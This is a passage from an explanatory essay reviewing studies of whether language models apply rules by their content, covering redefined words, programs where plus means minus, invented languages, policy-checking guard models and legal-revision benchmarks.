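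The models' mistakes often looked like matching bias, the habit of picking whatever the rule mentions. One rule required a lawyer to file a document if the car was *not* in front of the building. Two models chose to check the car in front of the building, as if the word "not" weren't there. We would expect similar mistakes from a system that responds to surface form.

Part of the gap between the two kinds of rule may come from how the questions were written. One arbitrary rule was that if a card does not show a musical note, the other side does not contain a word for a feeling. The cards showed a musical note, a percent sign, "Sad" and "Fast", and the expected answer was the percent sign and "Sad". But "Fast" isn't a musical note either, so a literal reading of the rule also requires checking the back of that card for a word for a feeling. The expected answer is right only if every card has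 a symbol on one side and a word on the other, which the basic prompt didn't mention.

Two of the four reasoning models picked "Fast" as well, and the researchers marked them wrong. Across the arbitrary rules, all four picked this sort of supposedly unnecessary card more often when the first half of the rule contained "not", which is when the literal reading can require it. So some of their errors may come from reading the rule more closely than the researchers expected. The rules about nurses and lawyers avoid the problem because everyone can tell what belongs on which side of the card. Familiar content helped the models there by filling a gap in the instructions, much as knowing about refunds helps a clerk decide when the 30 days start.

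### What it means to lose some accuracy but not all

If a model had only learned responses to familiar words, it should fail almost completely when those words are replaced with random strings. It could still get half the answers right on a yes-or-no test by guessing, but guessing would almost never produce a correct long plan. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ sequences, or about a trillion. Many problems have more than one solution, but not nearly enough for guessing to produce 231 correct plans out of 360. GPT-4.1 solved 20 plain problems and no disguised ones, as the association hypothesis predicts, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's results did not fit that prediction.

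If a model worked exactly like a classical planner, on the other hand, disguising the words would not affect its performance. All the models in that comparison did worse with disguised words, and there are at least two possible explanations. One is that ordinary names may suggest a good strategy. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put all the blocks on the table before building anything, which is easier to think of if you know you are dealing with blocks. The other is that random strings may be hard to keep track of, since they are easy to confuse with one another and each splits into many tokens. The extra reasoning that Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote fits either explanation.

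Two experiments could test why disguising the words lowers accuracy. If the disguised words no longer help the model choose a strategy, a hint about strategy in the disguised vocabulary should restore most of the lost accuracy. Short, distinct nonce words should lower accuracy less than long random strings if the problem is the strings themselves. GPT-3 scored the same with invented words and codes, which is slight evidence against the second explanation, but its laws were much smaller than these planning problems.

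Neither explanation is a reason to deny that the model follows the rules. A person who had to plan a kitchen move with every object and action renamed would also be slower and make more mistakes, and we would still say she was following the instructions. It would count against the model if, in a disguised problem, it ignored what the actions require and did whatever the strings happened to resemble.

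The puzzle Childsnack is about making sandwiches and serving them to children, some of whom can't eat gluten. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 40 of the 45 disguised problems, and nothing in its reasoning showed that it had recognised the puzzle. Like the clerk with the "blick" button, it used the content of its rules without connecting it to bread or children. To get the plans right, it still had to respect the restriction on gluten, whatever the restriction was called. A defender of grounding can say that it nevertheless didn't know what it was doing, because it never made that connection.

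## Whether a stated meaning overrides the usual one

When a rule redefines a familiar word instead of disguising it, habit makes the wrong answer more likely. If the shop's policy says that "refuse" means "grant", the assistant has to interpret a common word in a way that hardly anyone ever has.

Researchers first studied this kind of conflict with examples instead of definitions. You can set a language model a task by showing it a few solved cases, such as film reviews labelled "positive" or "negative", and then a new review. In 2022 Sewon Min and colleagues gave the solved cases random labels and found that this often made little difference. Goworek and Dubossarsky take this to suggest that the models used the examples mainly to recognise a kind of task they had already learned. It is hard to count this as a failure by the models, since random labels contain no rule to learn.

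In 2023 Jerry Wei and colleagues consistently flipped the labels on reviews, so that good ones were "negative" and bad ones "positive". Smaller models mostly kept to the usual labels, while the largest models of the time could switch. In the same year, Wu and colleagues changed the conditions of whole tasks, for example by asking for sums in base 9 or the output of programs in ThonPy, a version of Python that counts list positions from 1. GPT-4 often did much better than chance, but clearly worse than under the usual conditions.

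On short tasks, the gap that Wu and colleagues found has since almost disappeared in the best reasoning models, but it remains larger in many smaller models and in models that have to answer at once.

### Knowing the right answer and giving another

Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, also examined the effect of model size. They gave five Qwen3.5 models the same questions under two instructions. In a multiple-choice test, the standard instruction was to choose the correct option, and the unusual one was to choose an incorrect option. In the other two tasks, the unusual instruction was to give the opposite of a text's sentiment or twice the answer to an arithmetic problem.

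If a model picks a wrong option when told to, it may be obeying, or it may not know the right one. Farajidizaji and Raina therefore look only at questions the model gets right under the standard instruction, and ask how often it gives the same answer under the unusual one:

failure rate = (questions with the original answer under both instructions) ÷ (questions with the original answer under the standard instruction)

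The smallest model could solve only about 9% of one set of 180 arithmetic problems. When told to double the answers, it gave the original answer on 61% of the problems it could solve, but on only 15% of the whole set. The 15% figure alone would suggest that the model usually followed the instruction, so the problems it could solve need to be examined separately.

The results for questions about a short reading passage were typical:

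| Model size (billions of parameters) | Correct under the standard instruction | Failure rate when told to answer incorrectly |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 70% | 96% |
| 2 | 81% | 98% |
| 4 | 91% | 81% |
| 9 | 93% | 25% |
| 27 | 95% | 4% |

The smaller models could answer most of the questions correctly and kept giving those answers, while the largest model rarely did. When told to report the opposite sentiment, the largest model also complied, failing only 2% to 9% of the time. The set-up differs from that of Wei and colleagues, but the reversal is similar, and the largest model here, with 27 billion parameters, is far smaller than the ones that managed it in 2023.

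Larger models didn't always do better. On the same 180 arithmetic problems, the largest model failed 18% of the time and the next largest only 5%. The middle-sized models were also very sensitive to wording. Farajidizaji and Raina worded each instruction in three ways. On sentences from financial news, the 9-billion-parameter model failed 57% of the time on average, with a standard deviation of 47 points across the three wordings, so it must have nearly always obeyed one wording and hardly ever obeyed another. All three asked for the same thing, so the model's behaviour here depended heavily on surface form.

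The failure rate separates ignoring an instruction from being unable to answer the question, but it doesn't show whether a model can find the right answer and reject it in a single step. The models had to do this because Farajidizaji and Raina switched off their reasoning and, in two of the three tasks, scored only the first token. Hu and Frank found that extra demands of this kind lower the scores of small models most, so some of these models may have registered the instruction but been unable to carry it out so quickly. Letting them reason first would test this.

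The arithmetic results may also overstate how well models follow the instruction, because any number except the original answer counts as a success. A model that should double 12 but replies 17 would pass. Low failure rates therefore show that the instruction changed the answer, but not that the model doubled the number.

### One later sentence can undo a definition

Goworek and Dubossarsky made their 870 redefinitions by pairing 30 common words, such as "dog", "river" and "cold", with one another in both directions. In their example, the model is told to interpret "letter" as "mouse" and then has to continue "The cat chased the tiny gray". Averaged over all the pairs, the probability of the redefined word ("letter" here) rose from 0% to 59%, while that of the ordinary word ("mouse") fell from 18% to 2%. The ordinary word started at only 18% partly because other words could also complete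 these sentences.

The model wasn't just repeating a word from the instruction. The opposite instruction, to interpret "mouse" as "letter", contains the same two words, but it didn't lead the model to have the cat chase a letter.

Goworek and Dubossarsky then put one more sentence between the instruction and the sentence to be completed, without saying that the two were connected. With "letter" redefined as "mouse", the four kinds of sentence had these effects:

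| Added sentence | Its relation to the instruction | Effect on the completion |
|---|---|---|
| "The letter eats crumbs" | Reinforcing: uses "letter" for a mouse | Hardly any |
| "She mailed the letter" | Compatible: uses "letter" in its old sense | "Letter" becomes less likely but stays ahead |
| "The mouse eats crumbs" | Competing: still calls a mouse a "mouse" | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |
| "She mailed the mouse" | Contradicting: uses "mouse" for a letter | "Mouse" overtakes "letter" |

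So two of the four reversed the effect of the instruction. Without a redefinition, the same sentences made very little difference.

Whether the reversals are failures depends on what the instruction required. It specified how to interpret "letter" but left the meaning of "mouse" unchanged, so "The cat chased the tiny gray mouse" was still a good completion. Goworek and Dubossarsky acknowledge that their instruction concerns how to interpret a word, while their test measures which word the model produces. Read literally, the instruction never required the model to switch to "letter", so switching back broke no rule.

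In one of their alternative wordings, tried on 56 pairs, Goworek and Dubossarsky told the model to change only how it interpreted the words, not how it produced them. They report the same overall pattern. If so, the model kept producing redefined words after being explicitly told not to, which is a failure on any reading.

There is also a case for letting context modify a definition. Goworek and Dubossarsky point out that if someone says "Put the kettle on" and then asks whether there is any orange juice left, we adjust our idea of what she wants. Contracts often say that their definitions apply unless the context requires otherwise. Suppose the shop's policy defines "refuse" as "grant" and later says that staff may refuse to serve anyone who threatens them. A sensible clerk would read "refuse" in the ordinary way there but still apply the definition to refunds. The model acted more like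 a clerk who stopped applying the definition to refunds, since a remark about a mouse eating crumbs changed how it finished a sentence about a cat.

Much of this may have a simpler explanation, which is that models tend to repeat words from earlier in the prompt. In all four cases, the model ended up giving the higher probability to whichever of the two words the added sentence contained. Goworek and Dubossarsky mention this tendency and say that their results can't rule it out. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, because the added sentences had so little effect on their own, and because "She mailed the letter" made "letter" less likely. But once the redefinition has made both words plausible, a recent mention might be enough to decide between them. An experimenter could test this by adding a sentence that mentions the word without using it, such as "'Mouse' has one syllable." If this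 also reversed the effect, the model would be neither misapplying the definition nor interpreting it sensibly in context.

The experiment tested only Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a 2024 model, and recorded its next word without letting it reason, so we can't conclude that current models would drop a definition so easily. But doing so would be a serious weakness in any assistant the shop used, because a customer who wrote "please don't refuse" could undo the definition by accident.

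### Programs in which plus means minus

Unlike a single redefined word, a programming language leaves almost no room for argument about what the reader should do, because formal rules can state exactly what each symbol does. In *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a small version of C, with its grammar, a complete set of formal rules and one worked example. The models had to predict the final values of a program's variables.

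The rules describe a program's execution one small step at a time. In simplified form, the usual rule for "+" is:

if v₃ is the sum of v₁ and v₂, then "v₁ + v₂" becomes v₃

In the swapped version, it is:

if v₃ is v₁ minus v₂, then "v₁ + v₂" becomes v₃

Thimmaiah and colleagues swapped the meanings of addition and subtraction, so a program that sets x to 7 + 2 leaves x at 5. They also swapped multiplication with division, "less than" with "greater than", "equal" with "not equal", and "and" with "or". A loop written to run while x < 10 therefore runs while x is greater than 10. In another version, they kept the usual operations but wrote them with letters from the Caucasian Albanian script, which hardly anyone uses, so that familiarity with the symbols could neither help nor mislead.

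They first checked that the models could read the rules. Given an English description, most models almost always picked the matching rule from five, and they could also do the reverse. This was true of the swapped rules too. Any later trouble was therefore unlikely to come from the notation.

Thimmaiah and colleagues wrote the rules in two notations, called K and small-step semantics. The table gives the percentage of 162 short programs that some of the models got entirely right, with K first and small-step second:

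| Model | Usual meanings | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, answering at once | 29 / 25 | 4 / 5 | 12 / 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 75 / 77 | 3 / 2 | 56 / 48 |
| DeepSeek's reasoning version of Qwen 32B | 93 / 95 | 21 / 3 | 72 / 77 |
| QwQ 32B (reasoning) | 98 / 98 | 71 / 7 | 82 / 86 |
| o3-mini (reasoning) | 100 / 100 | 41 / 63 | 84 / 95 |
| GPT-5-mini (reasoning) | 99 / 100 | 79 / 79 | 94 / 99 |
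| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 100 / 99 | 97 / 98 | 94 / 100 |

No model without reasoning training got more than 8% right with swapped meanings. Prompting these models to work step by step helped them a great deal with the usual meanings and with new symbols, but not with swapped meanings. The reasoning models scored from 2% to 98%.

For most models, a familiar symbol with a new meaning was much harder than a symbol they had hardly seen. An inability to apply unfamiliar rules can't explain this, since the rules for the new symbols looked just as unfamiliar. The old meaning of "+" must have interfered. A model could have avoided the problem by replacing every "+" with "−", and so on, and then running the result as ordinary C. Llama could do that last step for about three-quarters of the programs.

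Llama could have scored 3% even if it applied the new meanings correctly at most steps, because a typical program took about 20 steps and one mistake could spoil the answer. If every step involved a swapped symbol, a model that got each step right 84% of the time would finish only 0.84²⁰, or about 3%, of such programs correctly. On the same assumptions, Llama's score of 56% with new symbols corresponds to about 97% accuracy at each step. Counting the wrong answers that exactly match what ordinary C would have produced would show how often the model ignored the definitions altogether.

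The choice of notation sometimes made a large difference. With swapped meanings, QwQ got 71% right when the rules were written in K but 7% when they were written in small-step semantics, although both described the same language and QwQ did equally well with them under the usual meanings. If behaviour should depend on a rule's content and not its notation, QwQ did badly here, even though it could clearly use the rules in K.

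In a second task, the models had to list the rules that apply as a program runs, for programs whose variables don't change until the last step. Swapped symbols were not consistently harder than new ones. In the K notation, for example, GPT-5-mini got 83% right with swapped symbols and 82% with new ones. Perhaps a model can find the rule for "+" just by looking for the symbol, and needs the new meaning only when it has to work out a result. If so, this is another case where a model identifies the right rule but fails to carry it out.

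The title *LLMs Lean on Priors* fits most of these models, but not Gemini 2.5 Pro on short programs, where swapping the meanings lowered its score by at most three points. Gemini did rely on the usual meanings when the programs were very long. On computer-generated programs with a median length of about 800 lines, it got 69% right with the usual meanings in the K notation, 49% with new symbols and 26% with swapped meanings. No model got more than 35% right when writing out every step of even a short program. Gemini did no worse at this with swapped meanings, so reliance on the usual meanings doesn't explain its low score.

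Thimmaiah and colleagues didn't test any programmers, and people also find it hard to suppress a practised response. In the Stroop task, they are slow to name the colour of the ink when the word spells the name of another colour, but nobody concludes that they can't follow the instruction. A programmer who had to read every "+" as a minus for 800 lines would surely make mistakes too, though probably not on nearly every 20-line program. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best result already shows that a language model can keep using a new set of meanings for a while.

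### Stories and translations in invented languages

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* reports tests with whole invented languages. The title refers to the view that a language model only stitches together words that tend to occur together. The strong form of this view is that such surface patterns explain everything a model does. The experimenters looked for tasks in which those patterns favour the wrong output. They collected 50 responses per task from each model and, in the tests described here, gave no examples of correct output.

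Most models showed clear differences on the story test, which separates using rare letter pairs such as "vf" and "px" from merely reading them. In GPT-4o's typical story, 57% of letter pairs came from the list of rare ones when the prompt asked for a story in the new language, and 0.2% when it only mentioned the rare pairs and asked for a story in English. The figures were 63% and 2% for Qwen3 with reasoning on, and 71% and 0.6% for OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public.

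These figures don't show that the models understood the difference between using and mentioning something, because a model could have responded only to the words "in English". The new language also had no vocabulary, and a meaningless string of rare pairs counted as a complete success.

Another test did involve what words mean. The models had to add an irrelevant verb to every clause and mark it with "-qw", as in "The sun rose studyqw over the horizon." When the prompt stressed that the extra verb should feel random and not be closely related to the clause's original verb, all the models chose less similar verb pairs, as measured by the distance between the words' vectors. Related words usually occur together in English, so the instruction moved the models away from a pattern that involves meaning as well as spelling.

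The translation tests are closest to redefinition, because one of them gives the same endings different meanings in two languages. In language A, "-qw" marks the past, "-jx" the present and "-kz" the future. In language B, "-jx" marks the past, "-kz" the present and "-qw" the future. The models had to translate this from A to B:

Mary Marypq-gvijw gjyqazkqw. Marypq-gvijw qtoqw.

It means that Mary spoke to her mother, and her mother smiled. The verbs keep their roots, but "-qw" has to become "-jx" to stay in the past. Language B puts the verb before the object, and it describes a mother as "she-before" someone, so Mary's mother is "pxmqiMary". The answer is:

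Mary gjyqazkjx pxmqiMary. PxmqiMary qtojx.

A model that kept the familiar ending would move both events into the future.

The other translation test replaced English with digits and punctuation. The prompt spelled out the digits as words, so the model couldn't copy any part of the answer. "Her mother's cat was happy" becomes "354075608095!-". Each 0 is a space, which leaves 354 (she, female, possessive), 756 (mother, possessive), 8 (cat) and 95 (is, past). The exclamation mark adds happiness and the dash ends the sentence. The digit 5 means "female" after a digit for a person and "past" after the verb.

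Qwen3 with reasoning sometimes produced exactly the right answer. In the digit test, the median similarity between its output and the right answer was 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1, based on how many short character sequences they shared. GPT-4o came next with 0.06, and OLMo 2 and Llama 3 scored 0.

Llama 3 was the only base model, without any training to follow instructions, and it had the weakest results. In the story test, its median share of rare pairs was 0.04% when it was supposed to use them and 0% when the prompt only mentioned them, a difference that could easily be chance. Its average in the first case was about 9%, so a few of its stories must have contained many of the pairs. In one response to the verb test, it also attached "-qw" to nouns and adverbs, writing "teacherqw" and "togetherqw", and then began to repeat itself.

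In the first translation test, even Llama's answers were closer to the right one than random strings were. But the right answer shares "Mary" and both verb roots with the sentence in the prompt, so a model that copied the sentence unchanged would also beat random strings. When the digit test removed this advantage, Llama showed no sign of following the rules. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* concludes that its hypothesis fails "even for base-model LLMs". The verb test gives some support for this, since Llama also chose less similar verbs when told to, but the other evidence is weak. Llama's mostly poor results are what we would expect if models depend heavily on instruction tuning to use what they have learned to follow a rule.

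The experimenters call the models' behaviour "meaning-mediated", by which they mean that the content of an instruction explains the output better than the usual patterns of its parts do. They explicitly don't claim human-like understanding, or even reasoning. Qwen3's behaviour fits this limited definition, because an exact answer such as "354075608095!-" is far too unlikely to come from the usual digit patterns, and searches of several large collections of training text found no copy of it. For GPT-4o, the story and verb tests are better evidence than the digit test.

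But the word "meaning" suggests more than these tests can establish. As with other redefinitions, a short conventional program could do the translation without connecting 8 to a cat. "Content-sensitive" would describe the result equally well and leave the question of grounding open.

None of these models is current either. Llama 3 and GPT-4o came out in 2024 (the details listed for GPT-4o are those of GPT-4, from 2023), and OLMo 2 and Qwen3 came out in the spring of 2025. The same Qwen3 model did far worse on the digit test with its reasoning switched off. Its parameters were identical in both cases, so it must already have had much of what it needed to apply the new meanings, and writing out intermediate steps allowed it to use them.

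## Whether models apply written policies by what they say

Policies written for people leave more work to the reader than the programs in which plus meant minus, which came with a rule for every symbol. Suppose the shop's policy has grown to fourteen rules, and a customer wants her money back for a kettle she bought 41 days ago that has never heated water. The assistant has to find the relevant rules, perhaps the 30-day limit and a rule about faulty goods. It also has to classify the case by deciding whether a kettle that doesn't heat is "faulty", and work out whether the rule about faulty goods is an exception to the limit.

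Companies already use models to apply written policies, often by having one model, called a guard, check another model's conversations. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) built DynaBench, a test for guards with 543 conversations and policies of up to 91 rules. To label their training data, they had GPT-4o judge one rule at a time, because general-purpose models do best that way. A guard, however, has to check a conversation against the whole policy at once. The general-purpose model Qwen3 became less accurate as policies grew from one rule to more than 40, so a policy can be hard to apply even if each of its rules is easy.

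### No vehicles in the park

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used a rule that bans vehicles from a public park to explain why classification can be difficult. The rule plainly covers cars, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates or a toy car with an electric motor. Hart called this feature of general words "open texture". Such words have a core of settled cases surrounded by a "penumbra" where competent speakers can disagree.

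In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) quotes the two handicaps that Hart thought all rule-makers face, "our relative ignorance of fact" and "our relative indeterminacy of aim". Rule-makers who ban vehicles from a park can't foresee everything that people will bring there. And until a child turns up with a toy car, they haven't decided whether quiet matters more than the child's fun.

People who have lived with park rules all their lives disagree about the toy car, which makes this problem different from that of plus and quus, where nobody seriously doubts that 68 + 57 is 125. Hart's critic Lon Fuller added a case that causes trouble even in the core. Some veterans want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but hardly anyone would think the rule was meant to keep it out. You have to know what the rule is for to see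 that the truck deserves an exception.

Grounding might matter most for open-textured words. When a park keeper decides whether an electric scooter counts as a vehicle, it helps to know how fast and quiet scooters are, and perhaps what it is like to jump out of the way of one. Harnad would expect a system without such experience to be at a disadvantage, though it might learn much about scooters and the purpose of parks from what people have written.

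There is a little evidence on this. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams asked GPT whether objects such as bicycles and skateboards are vehicles, and its answers matched people's reasonably well, according to Posner and Saran's *Judge AI* (2026). But lawyers have argued about Hart's rule against vehicles in the park for decades, so the model may have learned the answers from their arguments. A device that nobody has written about would be a fairer test, though the answers would be hard to mark because people disagree about borderline cases. Most experiments therefore use cases that the policy clearly settles, where grounding is least likely to make a difference.

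### Deleting the rule that a conversation breaks

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, started with conversations that broke a policy. They deleted only the rule or rules that each conversation broke and left the rest of the policy alone. A guard that had relied on the deleted rule should now call the conversation safe. The table shows how often this happened, together with an estimate of how many violations each guard caught when it had the full policy:

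| Guard | Violations caught with the full policy | Verdicts that changed to "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, answering at once | about 20% | 64% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasoning first | about 62% | 82% |
| DynaGuard-8B, trained to apply policies | about 53% | 36% |

The last column depends on which conversations it counts. If it counts every conversation that broke the policy, a guard that called everything safe would score 100%. Li and colleagues don't specify whether they left out the conversations that a guard had already called safe. Their other results suggest that they did. With the full policy, Qwen3-4B made about 200 errors on 543 conversations, and its F1 score, which combines missed violations with false alarms, was 0.269. The score is defined as

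F1 = 2 × violations caught ÷ (2 × violations caught + errors)

so Qwen3-4B must have caught about 37 violations. There were roughly 187, which means that it called about 80% of them safe. If the last column counted all violations, deleting the broken rule would have reduced the share that Qwen3-4B called safe from 80% to 64%, which makes little sense. The column probably counts only violations that the guard had caught.

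On that reading, a guard gets no credit for calling everything safe, but the figure for Qwen3-4B comes from about 37 conversations, so plausible values range from about 48% to 78%. The figure for DynaGuard-8B comes from about 100 conversations and is worrying on either reading. In nearly two-thirds of cases, this guard still reported a violation when the rule that had made the report correct was no longer in force.

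Li and colleagues also removed the whole policy, and all three guards then called almost everything safe. So the guards weren't simply flagging conversations that looked bad. DynaGuard-8B seems to have needed some rules to report a violation, but often not the rule that the conversation broke. A more charitable explanation is that one of the remaining rules could also be read as covering the conversation. If a shop deletes its 30-day limit but keeps "Do not make exceptions for regular customers", a guard might reasonably flag a late refund for a regular. An experimenter could test this by asking the guard to name the rule that the conversation breaks.

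### Shuffling the rules

Reordering a list of independent rules changes only its surface form. Li and colleagues gave guard models the same policies in the original order, in reverse and at random. DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to an average of 74.2%, and Qwen3-4B's from 75.6% to 72.8%. When Qwen3-4B reasoned first, its accuracy stayed at about 77%. GuardReasoner-3B's accuracy rose from 60.7% to 67.1% after shuffling, but the order of the rules shouldn't affect accuracy in either direction.

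The verdict stayed the same for 80% of conversations with Qwen3-4B, 89% when it reasoned first and 87% with DynaGuard-8B. The standard deviations of these figures add no information, although Li and colleagues also cite their large size as a sign that verdicts flip arbitrarily. Each conversation counts as either consistent or inconsistent, so the average determines the standard deviation. For Qwen3-4B, an average of 0.796 gives a standard deviation of √(0.796 × 0.204), or about 0.40, which matches the reported 40 points.

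These guards have three to eight billion parameters, and companies use models of this size because they are fast. We can't infer from their results that the leading models would also keep reporting violations of a deleted rule. The comparison between the two versions of Qwen3-4B fits the results on redefined symbols, where reasoning models also kept closer to the stated rules.

### Training on edited policies

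Surprisingly, DynaGuard-8B did worst, although it was the only one of the three guards in the deletion test with special training on policies. Li and colleagues think this training eroded its ability to reason about a policy. One guard isn't much evidence for that, but they found a similar weakness in the smaller DynaGuard-4B, which got 71.8% right on the original DynaBench and 59.5% on a version with many shuffled policies and some deleted rules. They trained their own guard on freshly sampled and shuffled lists, so it almost never saw the same policy twice, and its accuracy fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%.

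Feng, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGuard*, went further and trained guards on deliberately edited policies. Their material consists of records of what AI agents did, such as sending a document or changing a file. They edited it in three ways:

- They reordered and renumbered the rules, or added rules that the agent hadn't broken. The verdict should stay the same, apart from the rule numbers.
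- They kept the record and changed a permission, condition, threshold or exception in the policy, which can reverse the verdict.
- They kept the policy and changed the record, for example by having the agent refuse a request instead of carrying it out.

Small differences in wording can change whether an action breaks a rule. Suppose the shop's assistant tries to pay a late refund and fails because the payment system is down. It has broken the rule "Do not attempt to pay late refunds" but not the rule "Do not pay late refunds".

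The training set has 10,939 examples, and the guard has to list every broken rule. The table compares the accuracy of the largest AdaGuard model with that of other models, first on 1,000 new examples of the same kind and then on DynaBench:

| Model | Edited policies | DynaBench |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGuard-8B | 89.5% | 76.8% |
| Jev, a commercial model for policy checks | 82.4% | 83.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 76.1% | 83.1% |
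| DynaGuard-8B | 64.1% | 80.1% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, AdaGuard-8B's starting point | 58.9% | 51.9% |

AdaGuard-8B did best on the kind of material it was trained on. It also named exactly the right set of broken rules in 77.1% of those examples. GPT-5.2 did so in 52.7%, catching more violations but raising many false alarms. On DynaBench, however, AdaGuard-8B did worse than GPT-5.2, Jev and DynaGuard-8B, the last of which was trained on DynaBench material.

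Each specialist therefore lost much of its advantage on policies from another source. The guards may depend on the style of the policies they were trained on. But DynaBench contains conversations rather than records of agents' actions, so the guards also had to judge a different kind of evidence. AdaGuard-8B still did far better on DynaBench than the model it started from, so some of what it learned carried over.

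Feng and colleagues didn't train a version without the edited policies, so we can't tell how much the edits contributed. Overall accuracy also doesn't show how often a guard applies both the original policy and its edited version correctly, which is the most interesting result.

### When lawmakers change the law

Legislatures often revise laws, and a model may have been trained on thousands of judgments made under the old version. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *LawShift*, tested whether systems that predict the outcome of criminal cases adapt to a revised law. They divided articles of Chinese criminal law into parts, such as the offender, the act, the conditions and the sentence. They then created 31 types of revision by widening or narrowing a part, adding or removing a condition, or changing the sentence.

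Because no court has ruled under an invented law, there are no judgments to check the predictions against, so Han and colleagues worked out how each revision should affect a simple case and compared the predictions made before and after it. For instance, if a law that applied to everyone now applies only to officials, a shopkeeper who would have been guilty should go free.

The five systems tested ranged from older neural networks to large language models. All were reliable when the outcome should stay the same and struggled when it should change. Their reliability on unchanged outcomes doesn't show that they applied the revision, because a system that ignored it would also get those cases right. Language models adapted better than the other systems only when the revision changed the sentence imposed. That may be the easiest revision to apply, since the new number can be copied from the text.

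The systems also did better when a revision was explicit than when different wording implied the same change. Suppose the shop decides to accept late returns of faulty goods. It could add "except for faulty goods" to its 30-day rule, or write that the limit applies only to goods in working order. A clerk would treat the two versions alike. Han and colleagues suggest that the systems rely on matching keywords, which would explain why they did better with explicit revisions. Chen, Yeh and colleagues (2026), in *TW-LegalBench*, describe the problem as models relying on their priors, which include outdated law from their training data.

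Few other tests would reveal such a problem. *NitiBench+* (2026) surveyed 53 legal benchmarks and found that 44 cite statutes in their reference answers, but none grades a model on which version of a statute it used. A model can therefore do well on these benchmarks by remembering the law as it was when each one was written. *Which Changes Matter?* (2026) proposes testing legal models by editing the facts of a case, both in ways that should change the outcome and in ways that shouldn't.

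### Swapping the law and keeping the facts

Another approach is to keep the facts the same and change the law. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked models whether the facts of cases from the European Court of Human Rights violated Article 8, which protects private and family life. They then asked whether the same facts violated Article 3, which forbids torture and inhuman treatment. If prison staff read a prisoner's medical letters without consent, that may well violate Article 8, but it is almost certainly not torture.

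In the first version of the test, the verdict changed in 31% to 59% of cases, depending on the model. It is hard to know what to make of this, since some facts violate both articles and others neither. Sadhu and colleagues therefore repeated the test on cases in which the court had found a violation of exactly one of the two. They did something similar with US Supreme Court cases, asking whether a case was mainly about criminal procedure or about economic activity, and with confidentiality agreements, asking whether an agreement contained one obligation or another. A model that was always right would change its answer every time:

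| Model | Human rights cases | Supreme Court cases | Confidentiality agreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 48% | 33% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 52% | 37% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53% | 52% | 50% |
| Llama-3-8B | 21% | 47% | 64% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 43% | 67% | 67% |

The columns for court cases are based on at most 30 cases per model, and the last column on 10 to 12, so the differences between models may be due to chance. But all the figures are far below 100%, and random guessing would give 50%.

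An unchanged answer means that the model made a mistake, but not that it ignored the article. Someone who had read both articles carefully could still misjudge whether a prisoner's treatment was bad enough to count as inhuman. Sadhu and colleagues didn't test any lawyers, so we don't know how often a competent reader would fail to change her answer. When they reworded the original question about Article 8, the verdict changed in 14% to 23% of cases. Every model changed its verdict more often when the article changed than when only the wording did, so the content of the question had some effect.

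In a fourth test, each model read an excerpt from a US judgment and picked the correct summary of a precedent from five options. Sadhu and colleagues then changed only the precedent's name, to "Doe v. Roe". The models chose a different summary at most 22% of the time. Sadhu and colleagues recognise that the name may be redundant, which seems the natural explanation, since the excerpt still contained the facts and the legal discussion. A reader who goes by content should give the same answer, so this result counts slightly in the models' favour.

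*Cited but Not Consulted* also reports that when the prompt told models to name the law they relied on, they named the right one in 67% to 100% of responses, whether or not their verdict depended on it. Naming the relevant law is therefore poor evidence that a model has followed it. In Chen and colleagues' tests on Taiwanese criminal cases, by contrast, models predicted verdicts reasonably well but had trouble citing the exact article.

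### Precedent against sympathy

The facts stayed the same in the swapped-law tests, but Posner and Saran varied both the law and facts that shouldn't matter. They repeated an experiment that Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had run with 31 US federal judges and later with 91 law students. Everyone had to decide an appeal in a war crimes case. A general had supported an army that committed atrocities, and the question was whether he could be guilty of aiding the crimes if he hadn't specifically directed his help towards them.

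Half the participants received a real precedent according to which specific direction is necessary, which favours reversing the conviction. The other half received one according to which it isn't. The experimenters also varied the defendant. One version of him regretted the war and worked for reconciliation afterwards, while the other mocked the court. This has no bearing on the legal question. Posner and Saran ran GPT-4o 100 times, 25 for each combination. The table shows how often each group upheld the conviction, as calculated from the differences they report:

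| Group | Precedent favours conviction | Precedent favours reversal | Sympathetic defendant | Unsympathetic defendant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98% | 76% | 90% | 84% |
| Law students | 92% | 60% | 77% | 77% |
| Federal judges | 65% | 86% | 56% | 93% |

The judges were much harder on the unsympathetic defendant, and the precedent didn't sway them in the expected direction. The precedent affected GPT-4o's decisions, but the defendant's character had no significant effect. Posner and Saran conclude that GPT-4o applies precedent correctly, which is generous, because it still upheld three-quarters of convictions when the precedent favoured reversal. The precedent was persuasive rather than binding, so upholding them wasn't necessarily an error, but the precedent had a stronger effect on the students.

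Posner and Saran then told GPT-4o that real judges are influenced by sympathy and that it should take sympathy into account. GPT-4o mentioned the defendant's good deeds but dismissed them, and his character still had no significant effect on its decisions. The effect of the precedent disappeared, although GPT-4o continued to mention precedent in 89% of its explanations.

This makes the original result less impressive as a case of following rules. When GPT-4o ignored sympathy, it did what the law requires, but despite an instruction to the contrary. Posner and Saran suggest that it had learned the official story that judges apply the law and set their feelings aside. If so, it was conforming to the rule against sympathy out of habit. Alternatively, it may have treated the instruction as conflicting with its role as a judge and given priority to the role. The experiment doesn't distinguish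 these explanations.

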